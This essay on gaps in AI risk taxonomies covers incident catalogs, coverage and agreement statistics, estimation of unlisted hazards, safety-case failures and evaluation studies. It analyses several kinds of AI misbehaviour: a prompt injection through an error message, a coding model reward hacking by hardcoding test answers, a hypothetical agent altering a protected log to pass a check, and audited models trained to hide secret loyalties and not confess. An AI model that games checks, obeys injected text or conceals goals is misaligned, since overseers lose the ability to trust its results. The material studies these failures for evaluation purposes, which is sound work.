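To find out which harms a taxonomy misses, researchers need something to compare it with. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares the concerns of developers and researchers with harms that have occurred. It takes the developers' concerns from model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of about 460,000 cards in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those contained an unfilled template. The rest yielded 37,401 mentions of risks. The researchers' concerns come from the MIT repository, and the harms come from 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. The study sorted all three sets into the MIT repository's seven domains.

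| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% compared with 24%). They wrote little about fraud and manipulation, which made up 15% of incidents.

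The developers' column may reflect copying as much as concern. Among the cards with a risk section, 96% of the sections were exact duplicates of another, and the comparison counts a copied warning every time it appears. The incident column is biased toward harms that are easy to report as events. A journalist can write about a deepfake scam because it has a victim, a date and a sum of money, but growing inequality is much harder to report this way. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of researchers' entries but only 4% of incidents. The study reasonably describes the researchers' emphasis as forward-looking rather than mistaken, so the incident database can't simply be used to judge whether the other two columns are correct.

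The study also sorted everything into the same seven domains, so it measures how much attention each domain gets but could not have revealed a harm that fits none of them.

La Malfa and colleagues looked for missing categories by checking whether each of their 15 workplace categories had a full, partial or no match in ten earlier classifications, including AIR 2024, the MIT repository and Microsoft's list. Nine of the ten fully covered discrimination, but none fully covered operational failures, such as an agent halting a business process, or strategic failures. Eight didn't cover operational failures at all, and seven didn't cover strategic failures at all. Only two fully covered manipulation by the AI system itself.

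Some of these gaps arise because the lists sort risks differently. La Malfa and colleagues name categories after what happens to a worker or a company, while other lists often name the technical fault. In a later exercise, a family doctor classified a case about prescribing the wrong medication under both the workplace taxonomy and the MIT list. She thought the workplace taxonomy captured the danger to the patient, whereas the MIT list emphasised the AI's failure. An engineer needs the cause to reproduce the fault, while a hospital needs the consequence to protect its patients. The check also shows only what the ten lists lack compared with the workplace taxonomy. A similar check starting from the MIT list might well find gaps in the workplace taxonomy.

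The same exercise showed that broad categories can hide gaps in a taxonomy. Twenty-six workers each classified five cases under three taxonomies, with the option to answer "no good fit". They found a category more than 96% of the time with every taxonomy. By that measure the MIT list was almost complete, but 52% of the choices under it went to one category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Nearly any new harm can fit in a category that broad, so people may not notice that it is new.

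Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit taxonomy with each of the MIT list's 24 subdomains. Theirs fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3: environmental harm, the concentration of power, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Within the partly covered subdomains, it included cyberattacks but not weapons development. It also had several entries that the MIT list lacked, such as unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion.

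The Reddit taxonomy's gaps follow from how Rowe and colleagues built it. Some posts discussed the missing subjects, but too few to form a category. The language model reduced the posts to about 43,000 distinct concerns, and only the 20,000 most common went into the final sorting. This method is sensible for finding out what bothers many people but poor at finding a rare catastrophe, which may be mentioned in a single post or in none.

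The initial filter may also have missed more relevant posts than its reported accuracy suggests. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts the filter had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Their figures imply that 15 accepted posts were irrelevant and 1 rejected post was relevant, so the filter caught 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample, or 97%. But the filter rejected about 5.2 million posts overall. If 1 in 50 of those was relevant, it missed around 100,000, and its true catch rate was nearer 80%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single post, but it shows how a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts can make a filter look better than it is.

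The main advantage of user reports is speed. Posts about lost AI companions jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Rowe and colleagues say these increases were visible in the data within days. But they found them afterwards, with a taxonomy built from the full 18 months of posts, so they haven't yet shown that their method would have detected the increases at the time. The whole analysis cost about $3,500, which makes it practical for a company to try.

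### When two people would file the same harm differently

All these comparisons require somebody to decide which category a harm belongs to. Rowe and colleagues' taxonomy, for instance, puts prompt injection and jailbreaking in a single subcategory, although they involve different attackers and defences. In a prompt injection, such as the coding agent's bug report, the attacker is an outsider and the user is usually a victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Developers can limit injections by stopping the system from treating outside text as orders, but they rely mostly on training and filters to make it refuse dangerous requests from users.

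Merging two kinds of attack into one category can hide a weakness to one of them. Suppose a system resists 95% of jailbreaks and 55% of prompt injections. If a benchmark has 100 prompts of each kind, the merged score is 75%. If it has 180 jailbreaks and 20 injections, the same system scores 91%. A company might then give the system access to its email without realising how easily a malicious message could take control of the system.

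There are also good reasons to merge the two. An attacker can hide a jailbreak inside an injected message, and a reader of a short Reddit post often can't tell which kind of attack took place. Even if separated, the two would still overlap with other categories. In one post, a coding assistant tried to fix an error by running a command hidden in the error message, which let a hacker into the user's computer. Rowe and colleagues discuss this prompt injection under agents that act without permission, which is also accurate. They allow several labels for each post, which avoids a forced choice but makes counts harder to compare across categories.

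Researchers measure how clear their boundaries are by having two people judge the same cases separately. In the Reddit study, two researchers looked at 60 posts and judged whether all, some or none of the labels that the language model had assigned were right. They gave the same answer for 71.7% of the posts, or 43 of them. Some of this agreement would occur by luck. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

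kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Rowe and colleagues got 0.309, which is low. They put more weight on Gwet's AC1, which was 0.645. It uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. The scores imply a chance agreement of 59% for kappa and about 20% for AC1. The estimates differ because most of the labels were right. Two careless judges who marked every label right would always agree, so kappa counts much of the agreement as chance. Rowe and colleagues have a fair case that kappa is too harsh here. Even so, the two researchers disagreed about 17 of 60 posts, and they were checking labels, which is easier than choosing them from a list of 59.

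Disagreements like these affect the coverage figures. When the same study compared its taxonomy with the MIT list, the two researchers at first agreed on 21 of the 24 subdomains and settled the other three by discussion, so another pair might have reached counts slightly different from 13, 8 and 3.

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, the effect may be larger. GPT-4o sorted the incidents and the developers' mentions, while people sorted the researchers' risks. In a test on the researchers' risks, GPT-4o matched the human labels 83% of the time, and it put 32 risks, about 3% of the repository, under malicious use when people had filed them elsewhere. A similar tendency with incidents could explain part of the gap between 22% for incidents and 17% for researchers. It is much less likely to explain the gap between incidents and the developers' 4%, because GPT-4o sorted both.

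La Malfa and colleagues checked the boundaries between their categories by measuring how similar the definitions were in wording and meaning, and found little overlap. But two people applying these definitions could still put the same case in different categories.

### Estimating what nobody has listed

Comparing two lists can't reveal a harm that is missing from both. Ecologists have a similar problem with unseen species, and software testers with undiscovered bugs. Both use statistics to estimate how much they have missed, based on the pattern of what they have found so far. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

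I. J. Good published one such method in 1953, in a paper on the frequencies of animal species, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a team has sorted 400 incident reports into categories, and 12 of the categories contain exactly one report. If the team set aside one report at random, there would be a 12 in 400 chance that it was the only one of its kind, in which case the other 399 would have given no hint of its category. The Good-Turing method assumes that the next report to arrive is in the same position:

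chance that the next report needs a new category ≈ categories seen once / total reports = 12/400 = 3%

The result, 3%, is the probability that the next report falls in a missing category. It doesn't show how many categories are missing, because the 3% could come from one fairly common harm or from hundreds of very rare ones. It also doesn't measure how severe the missing harms are.

The method assumes that each report is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of harms. Software testers can come close to meeting this assumption in fuzzing, where a program feeds random inputs to another program to see what breaks. Marcel Böhme proposed in 2018 that testers treat each new behaviour of the program as a new species and estimate the chance that the next input will reveal another. AI incident reports fit the assumption much less well, because a new model can suddenly change the mix of harms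 and one viral story can prompt dozens of similar reports.

The estimate also depends on how people record the harms. If the team puts its 12 unusual reports into a catch-all category, no category has exactly one report and the estimated chance falls to zero. Copied reports also lower the estimate, because they make a harm that one person reported look like one that several people reported. The Reddit study's cutoff would remove many of the rare concerns that the method relies on. Most importantly, the estimate covers only harms that people report. If workers never report the slow loss of their skills, the 3% doesn't include that harm.

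The other method, capture-recapture, uses two searches instead of one. The Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen used the idea with marked fish in the 1890s. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch and counts how many are marked. The smaller the marked share, the larger the estimated population.

Suppose two teams separately look for hazards in the same AI product. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 30 hazards, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the hazards as well, its 40 hazards imply a total of 100:

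estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different hazards, so about 42 remain.

This calculation assumes that the set of hazards doesn't change between searches, that the teams work independently, that all hazards are equally easy to find, and that everyone can tell when two entries describe the same hazard. Teams of people with similar training are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there are 100 hazards, but because the teams think alike, 24 hazards appear on both lists instead of 12. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 different hazards and would conclude that only about four remain, when the true number is 54. If one team instead looked at privacy and the other at physical safety, very few hazards would appear on both lists and the estimate would be far too high.

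Independent teams can also underestimate the total if some hazards are more obvious than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 hazards are obvious, and each team has a 70% chance of finding each one, while the other 50 are obscure, with a 10% chance. Each team would find about 40 hazards, and about 25 of those would be found by both teams, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate would be 40 × 40 / 25 = 64 hazards instead of 100. Selective reporting causes the same error when the estimate is based on two incident databases. Both contain the harms that journalists like to cover, so they overlap heavily and the estimate is too low.

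Software engineers have tested the method on reviews of designs and code. Stephen Eick and colleagues applied it to software design reviews in 1992. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared several versions of it using data from real inspections. They found that with too few inspectors no version was accurate enough, and that the estimates could be much too low. Estimates based on just two teams may therefore be unreliable.

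Nobody seems to have published either estimate for a list of AI hazards, and the existing taxonomies are poorly suited to it. The Reddit taxonomy has 47 subcategories and the MIT list has 24. The formula gives about 87 kinds of harm (24 × 47 / 13) if only full matches count as shared, and about 54 (24 × 47 / 21) if partial matches count too. Neither figure is reliable, because several Reddit entries often correspond to one MIT entry, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as the same harm.

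A developer could run a better version on a single product. It would need several teams with different backgrounds, who agree beforehand on how specifically to describe hazards and don't share notes until they have finished. Similar teams and obvious hazards both push the estimate of remaining hazards down, so a high estimate would be a good reason to keep looking, but a low one would be much weaker evidence that the list is nearly complete.

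## When naming a risk is taken for explaining it

A team may also stop looking for hazards because its list seems to account for everything that has happened so far. People file each incident under a heading and come to treat the heading as an explanation. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI evaluators do this. The evidence that it can happen comes from psychology experiments, accident investigations and philosophy, and applies to AI only by analogy. One part of the argument, a probability calculation, applies directly because it holds for any set of tests that covers only listed dangers.

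### What an explanation adds to a label

Classifying an event means deciding what kind of event it is, predicting it means saying beforehand that it will happen, and explaining it means identifying what it depended on. People can do one of these well and fail at the others. Simon Newcomb wrote in 1886 that fever was more common where people took more quinine. Anyone with the sales records could have predicted which regions had a lot of fever. But people took quinine because they lived in regions where fever was common, so banning the drug would not have prevented fever and would have deprived the sick of it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) uses this example and argues that a model that predicts well often gives scientists the false impression that they understand the cause.

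A fairly simple way to test an explanation is to ask what would have happened if things had been different. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating explanations as answers to such questions. The more of them a person can answer, the better they understand the event. Isaac Newton once failed a test of this kind. In the 1690s somebody asked him which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, and he calculated the right answer. But according to Shiffrin and colleagues, the reason he gave would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem.

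AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a model earns reward in training without doing the intended task. Suppose a company trains a coding model to write a program that calculates delivery charges, and rewards the model whenever its program passes ten tests. The model can read the tests, and it writes a program that contains only the ten expected answers. The program passes every test but gets the charge wrong for almost every real parcel. An evaluator correctly files the case under "reward hacking".

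If someone then asks why the model copied the answers, "because it was reward hacking" only repeats the description. The label fits at least three different causes, and they differ in what would have happened under other conditions:

| Possible cause | If the instructions had forbidden copying | If the task had been easier | If the model had not had its earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions were ambiguous | No copying | Copying | Copying |
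| The task was too hard for the model | Copying | No copying | Copying |
| Earlier training had rewarded shortcuts | Copying | Copying | No copying |

Real results would be less tidy because several causes can combine. Still, the company could run all three comparisons and use the results to choose a remedy, such as rewriting its instructions, letting the model report that it can't finish a task, or changing what it rewards. Hiding the tests would stop the copying whatever the cause, since the model can't copy answers it can't read. The company might then consider the problem solved, while a model whose training had rewarded shortcuts found another shortcut.

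The label is still useful because it rules out plain incompetence, since the model did earn its reward, and lets the company collect and count similar cases. If the model could read the tests in most past cases, the company can predict more trouble wherever the model can read the tests. But it could make that prediction without knowing which of the three causes was at work.

### Why a label can feel like an answer

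A "semantic stopsign" is a word people use to end a chain of questions when there is an obvious next one. The writer Jonathan Wallace made the point about answering "God" when asked what caused the universe, since the natural next question is where God came from. In the delivery example, the obvious next question is why this model took this shortcut on this task.

A term is a stopsign only when people use it and then stop investigating. An evaluator who says "reward hacking" and then starts varying the instructions is using the term to label a problem they are still studying. People can also misuse this criticism by dismissing any term they dislike as a stopsign without giving a reason.

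In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers an account of why people stop investigating a question. Nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly, so people need a rough signal that they have thought about something enough. They take confusion as a signal to continue and a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop. The feeling often accompanies real understanding. People who understand a subject can easily classify new cases, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on. But a system of thought that makes these activities easy can produce the same feeling even if the system is wrong.

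One of Nguyen's examples is the conspiracy theory, in which every event fits the plot, including the evidence against it. Another is the numerical reporting used by large institutions. At a university where he once worked, staff entered their students' test scores under standard "learning outcomes". The database then automatically used the scores as evidence that the department was succeeding, then the college, then the university with its "Core Values". Nguyen could see exactly how each claim supported the next without finding out whether the outcomes described an education well.

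Evaluators can similarly turn marks on AI tests into category scores, then into a rating and a release decision. Each step is easy to follow, and none requires anyone to ask whether the categories are the right ones. Classifying cases is also easy, and the workers in La Malfa and colleagues' exercise almost always found a category for each one.

Nguyen adds that people inside an institution readily accept information in its standard terms but keep questioning information in any other form. A manager knows at once what to do with "privacy: 92%". An engineer who reports that an agent did something strange with the log files, but can't say which category it belongs to, has much more explaining to do, even though her report may be more important.

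Mistakes of this kind last longest in fields without an obvious check. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when their bridges fall down. Programmers use coding agents constantly, so a faulty account of how one fails may also come to light within days. But a faulty account of how AI might contribute to a rare catastrophe could survive for years because there would be no failures to contradict it.

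Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The experiments he cites concern a simpler claim, that people more readily believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible font. He accepts that few people would abandon an important inquiry just because an idea was easy to read. He argues for the larger claim on the grounds that it would explain a range of findings from psychology, sociology and history.

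There is stronger evidence that people overrate their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the design. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski reports that they re-rated their initial understanding after each of these stages, that the ratings dropped strongly, and that many were shocked by how little they knew. People overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots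 or how to cook pasta.

Keil suggested several reasons. People rarely write explanations, so they rarely discover the gaps in them, and it isn't obvious when an explanation is complete. People may also mistake what they can see by looking at an object for what they know about it. Another reason, particularly relevant to labels, is that explanations have levels, and someone who understands what a car's brakes are for may feel that they also understand the parts underneath. "Reward hacking" likewise describes a failure at the top level, and an evaluator who understands the description may overestimate what they know about the training that produced the failure.

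Other researchers read the results differently. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. On this reading, some participants fairly rated how well they could operate the device. Meyers et al. (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so the drop in ratings may come partly from a general loss of confidence and not only from gaps in the particular explanation.

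Researchers have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices. Ylikoski hypothesizes that it is common among scientists, because journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but almost none for explanations. Scientists working on an open problem also have no expert answer to compare with their own, and they depend on colleagues in other fields whose understanding they can't judge. The same conditions apply to a team assessing biological risk from AI, where the virologist and the machine learning engineer rely on each other. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a related illusion in which people who know they don't understand something assume that the best experts do.

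Researchers could easily repeat Rozenblit and Keil's experiment with AI evaluators. The evaluators would rate how well they understand why models hack rewards, write a causal explanation of one real case, and then rate their understanding again.

### Safety work that leaves beliefs unchanged

Engineers have seen whole organisations make this kind of mistake. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people confidence "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term applies to a specific activity, such as a single test or review, that somebody expected to provide information about safety but that didn't change what decision makers believed. It doesn't cover a test that nobody ran, or a warning that managers believed but didn't act on.

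A good test of a safe product would also leave beliefs unchanged. Rae and Alexander therefore looked at past accidents and chose activities that investigators had linked to a contributing cause. In two of their four cases, much of the damage came from the use of a category.

One example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The original design required that no debris come off the shuttle's external fuel tank, but insulating foam repeatedly did, and it damaged the heat-resistant tiles. NASA at first classed this as an "in-flight anomaly", which it could not close without showing that there was no threat to flight safety. Successive reviews closed the anomalies anyway. After a flight with the largest area of tile damage up to then, NASA recorded the foam as an "accepted risk", apparently as one line in a hazard log. The entry recorded NASA's decision, but nobody could have used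 it to work out how large a piece of foam would destroy a shuttle, or which part of the wing it would have to hit.

A report for the flight before *Columbia*'s last put the chance of losing foam from the same place at 1%, but investigators later estimated 10%. When foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch, a software tool predicted dangerous damage. Analysts believed the tool was too cautious and judged the damage acceptable, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

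The second case was an Australian government programme in 2009 that paid for home insulation. Some people warned officials about "fraud", by which they meant, among other things, that untrained installers would do dangerous work. The officials thought this meant financial fraud, and their early audits mostly checked paperwork. The industry had also raised training and the danger of electrocution directly, but after a series of risk workshops the programme's risk register included neither training nor workplace safety. Four people died on insulation jobs, two of them electrocuted while using metal staples with foil insulation.

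In the other two cases, people relied too heavily on a test. Before a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people in 2010, the crew tested whether cement had sealed the well. The pressure rose, which should have counted as a failure. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", in which pressure from outside squeezed the drill pipe. Unlike a mere label, this explanation described a mechanism, so the crew could have asked what else would be true if it were real. Instead, they repeated the test on a smaller pipe and declared a pass, although the main pipe was still at high pressure.

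The fourth case concerns the lithium batteries in Boeing's 787. The battery manufacturer drove a nail through one cell and concluded from this one documented test that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. It had not run the test at the battery's highest operating temperature or on the final design. Another supplier relied on the conclusion in its risk analysis, Boeing relied on that analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's work without finding the problem. These reviews added very little evidence to the original test. In January 2013, overheating spread from cell to cell in two aircraft.

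Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness. People may already believe the system is safe, care more about compliance than danger, or count an assessment as successful when it finds nothing. Managers may want a definite answer. The analysts may lack the skill or the right method, or work apart from the system's designers and operators. There may be no time or money to fix what they find. An AI company could easily meet several of these conditions just before a release.

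The study can't show how much these conditions matter. Rae and Alexander looked only at disasters, with the benefit of hindsight, and accepted the investigators' causal claims at face value. They also believe that the conditions exist in many, perhaps most, organisations that run dangerous systems. Most of those organisations are not about to have a disaster, so the conditions alone predict disasters poorly. They describe their own causal claims as cautious hypotheses.

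The clearest example of a document replacing a search for dangers is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Independent reported that a military board of inquiry found leaking fuel had touched a hot-air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government-commissioned inquiry, called the safety case a "lamentable job" that had "missed the key dangers".

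According to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence, but it was a weaker guide to the present condition of an ageing aircraft that the RAF had modified extensively. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* summarises the review and lists two fire risks, from a hot-air duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified both and prevented the loss.

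The review also criticised safety cases more generally. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists faults including safety cases written to reach the desired answer, audits that checked the production process and not the product, and finished documents that sat on a shelf. Haddon-Cave proposed calling them "risk cases" instead. Rae and Alexander thought renaming a common practice would cause confusion, but they agreed that people make different choices when trying to demonstrate safety than when looking for danger.

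But Haddon-Cave himself described the Nimrod safety case as incompetent work. It is therefore good evidence that an expensive document can reassure people while missing what matters, but weaker evidence that a framework would mislead a careful team.

### What remains after a clean result

Even a careful team with excellent tests will learn nothing about dangers its tests don't cover. Suppose evaluators believe there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous by a route on their list, a 5% chance that it is dangerous by an unlisted route, and an 85% chance that it is not dangerous. (These figures are invented, and for simplicity a model has at most one dangerous route.) The tests catch 90% of listed dangers and no unlisted ones, and they never raise a false alarm. The overall chance of a clean result is

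(0.10 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 1) + (0.85 × 1) = 0.91

Dividing each term by 0.91 gives the probabilities after a clean result:

| | Before the tests | Chance of a clean result | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous by a listed route | 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Dangerous by an unlisted route | 5% | 100% | 5.5% |
| Not dangerous | 85% | 100% | 93.4% |

The clean test result lowers the total chance of danger from 15% to 6.6%, but the unlisted route's share of that chance rises from a third to five sixths.

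A second evaluator is sure that the list is complete. She gives the unlisted route a probability of zero and moves its 5% to "not dangerous". After the same clean result, she puts the total danger at 1.1%, a sixth of the first evaluator's figure. No result from these tests can raise her estimate for the unlisted route, because updating a hypothesis's probability means multiplying it by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero.

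The first evaluator doesn't learn about the unlisted route from these tests either. An unlisted danger and a safe model both produce a clean result every time, so the odds between them stay at 5 to 85 however often she repeats the tests. Her advantage is that she knows where most of the remaining danger lies, which affects what she should do next. A clean result from a second, independent round of the same tests would lower the total danger from 6.6% to about 5.7%. A clean result from an open-ended search would instead lower it to about 4.5%, even if the search catches only 40% of unlisted dangers. Most published benchmarks cover risks that people already know how to trigger, so adding another benchmark will often be more like repeating the tests than running the search.

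After a clean result, the unlisted route is the larger danger only if its original probability was higher than the listed danger's probability multiplied by the share the tests miss, which here is 10% × 10%, or 1%. This cutoff falls as the tests improve. If the evaluators had good reason to put the unlisted route at 0.1%, they would do better to improve their existing tests.

Nobody can calculate the 5% precisely. "Some unlisted route" is also a label, and it doesn't indicate what would make the danger appear or go away. It keeps a place in the calculation for routes the evaluators may have missed, which they still have to identify.

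### When a framework helps inquiry

A complete understanding of almost anything would take too long and might be impossible, so inquiry has to stop somewhere. Ylikoski considers a feeling that prompts people to stop very useful, even though it is unreliable. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, points out that people get by with rough frameworks because they can also judge whose expertise to rely on. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, notes that all explanations are incomplete and asks whether this alone means that scientists have an illusion of understanding. He recommends that they treat explanations as provisional and expose the gaps with formal models and preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data.

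It is reasonable to stop explaining when the answer to the next question would not change the decision. If the company only wants to keep the delivery program away from its customers, a programmer can read the code and reject it, and "reward hacking" is enough explanation. But if the company is about to train its next model with the same rewards, it needs to know which of the three causes was responsible.

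Shared categories can also start an inquiry. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that people notice an anomaly only when they know precisely what to expect. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 after he saw a coated screen glow when he expected it to stay dark. Someone without his training would have thought nothing of the glow. Similarly, deleted customer records surprise a team whose threat model assumes that trouble starts with an outsider, while a team with no threat model might treat them as one more bug.

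Kuhn also described how categories can hide an anomaly. In a psychology experiment, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, a few of which had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. People usually identified these as ordinary cards without hesitation, and most noticed the problem only after longer looks. A category is more likely to reveal an anomaly if it is specific enough for a case to contradict it. Hardly anything an AI system does could contradict a category as broad as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

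In work published in 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging revisions to a theory by whether they lead to new predictions that turn out to be right. He accepted that scientists protect their central ideas by adjusting the assumptions around them. For example, when Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier assumed an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

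By this standard, a team that responds to the deleted customer records by adding a category called "record deletion" has achieved little, since the category covers only what has already happened. Suppose the team instead proposes that the agent will use any password it can reach when that is the quickest way to pass a check. The team can now predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet. For example, if a check fails because of an entry in a protected log, and the agent can reach the log's password, the team would expect the agent to alter the log.

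Lakatos was thinking of research that lasts for decades, and he allowed that a failing programme might recover, so his standard doesn't tell a company when to give up on a framework. But the team can build the log test in a few days. If the agent leaves the log alone in run after run, the team has good reason to doubt its new assumption, although no result of that test would count against a category called "record deletion".

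## How evaluators test the threat model itself

When evaluators ran the bug-report test on the coding agent 200 times, they assumed that the danger came from an outsider, that the attacker would want the password, and that a person who approves a network address has thought about it. Evaluators can test these assumptions too. They might check whether approvers read the requests, or ask someone who has never seen the threat model to use the agent for a week and write down anything worrying.

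Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed attack a system to look for failures already on a list. The result is a number for the failure, which usually leads evaluators to update a parameter in the threat model. Testing the assumptions behind the list can lead them to revise the threat model's structure, for example when they learn that attackers don't get stuck where analysts expected.

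### An experiment on one causal link

Threat models for biological weapons often assume that an AI model with expert knowledge of laboratory methods can help a beginner do laboratory work. There is good evidence that leading models have this knowledge, since they outperform experts on several written tests, but such tests don't measure whether it helps a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

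The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main question in advance.

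The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with model users being anywhere from a quarter as likely to finish as the others to 2.6 times as likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

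After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for these participants and models.

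The trial also showed that the researchers had misjudged which tasks beginners would find hard. They had expected one task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group completed it. Other tasks were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. For a threat model that assumes beginners will get stuck at a particular step, these findings may matter more than the comparison between the groups.

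The trial gives no basis for applying the figure of 1.4 to newer models. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The models often gave wrong answers on one task, and a more accurate model could remove that obstacle. Users may also become better at getting help from models, since these participants had only four hours of training and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. They also did not test skilled groups, who might use a model to save time on work they can already do.

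Their result is still evidence against treating any model's exam score as a measure of uplift. Anyone planning a new trial can also use the internet-only group's results to help decide how many people to recruit. But a new trial would be slow. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the last session, and developers release new models more often than that.

Tests on a computer are quicker than laboratory tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices. Ten without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific background and some programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Researchers could repeat such a study more easily for each new model, but it doesn't test laboratory work, so they would still have to assume that success on these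 tasks carries over to the laboratory.

### Flaws that somebody has hidden

An experiment like the biology trial tests a causal link that someone has already proposed. To test whether auditors can discover a problem that nobody has described to them, organisers can train a model to have a flaw and hand it over without saying what the flaw is. Samuel Marks and colleagues published a blind exercise of this kind in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reused several of its techniques in a much larger set of tests.

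They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each one into a model in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

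The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools for examining or altering a model's internal workings helped with some models but not others, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

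Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model. The best tool worked in more than 80% of audits when they had used documents, but it lost most of its advantage when they had used conversations and the stronger training against confessing. A flaw that develops by accident may resemble neither case, so 58% isn't an estimate of how many real flaws an audit would catch.

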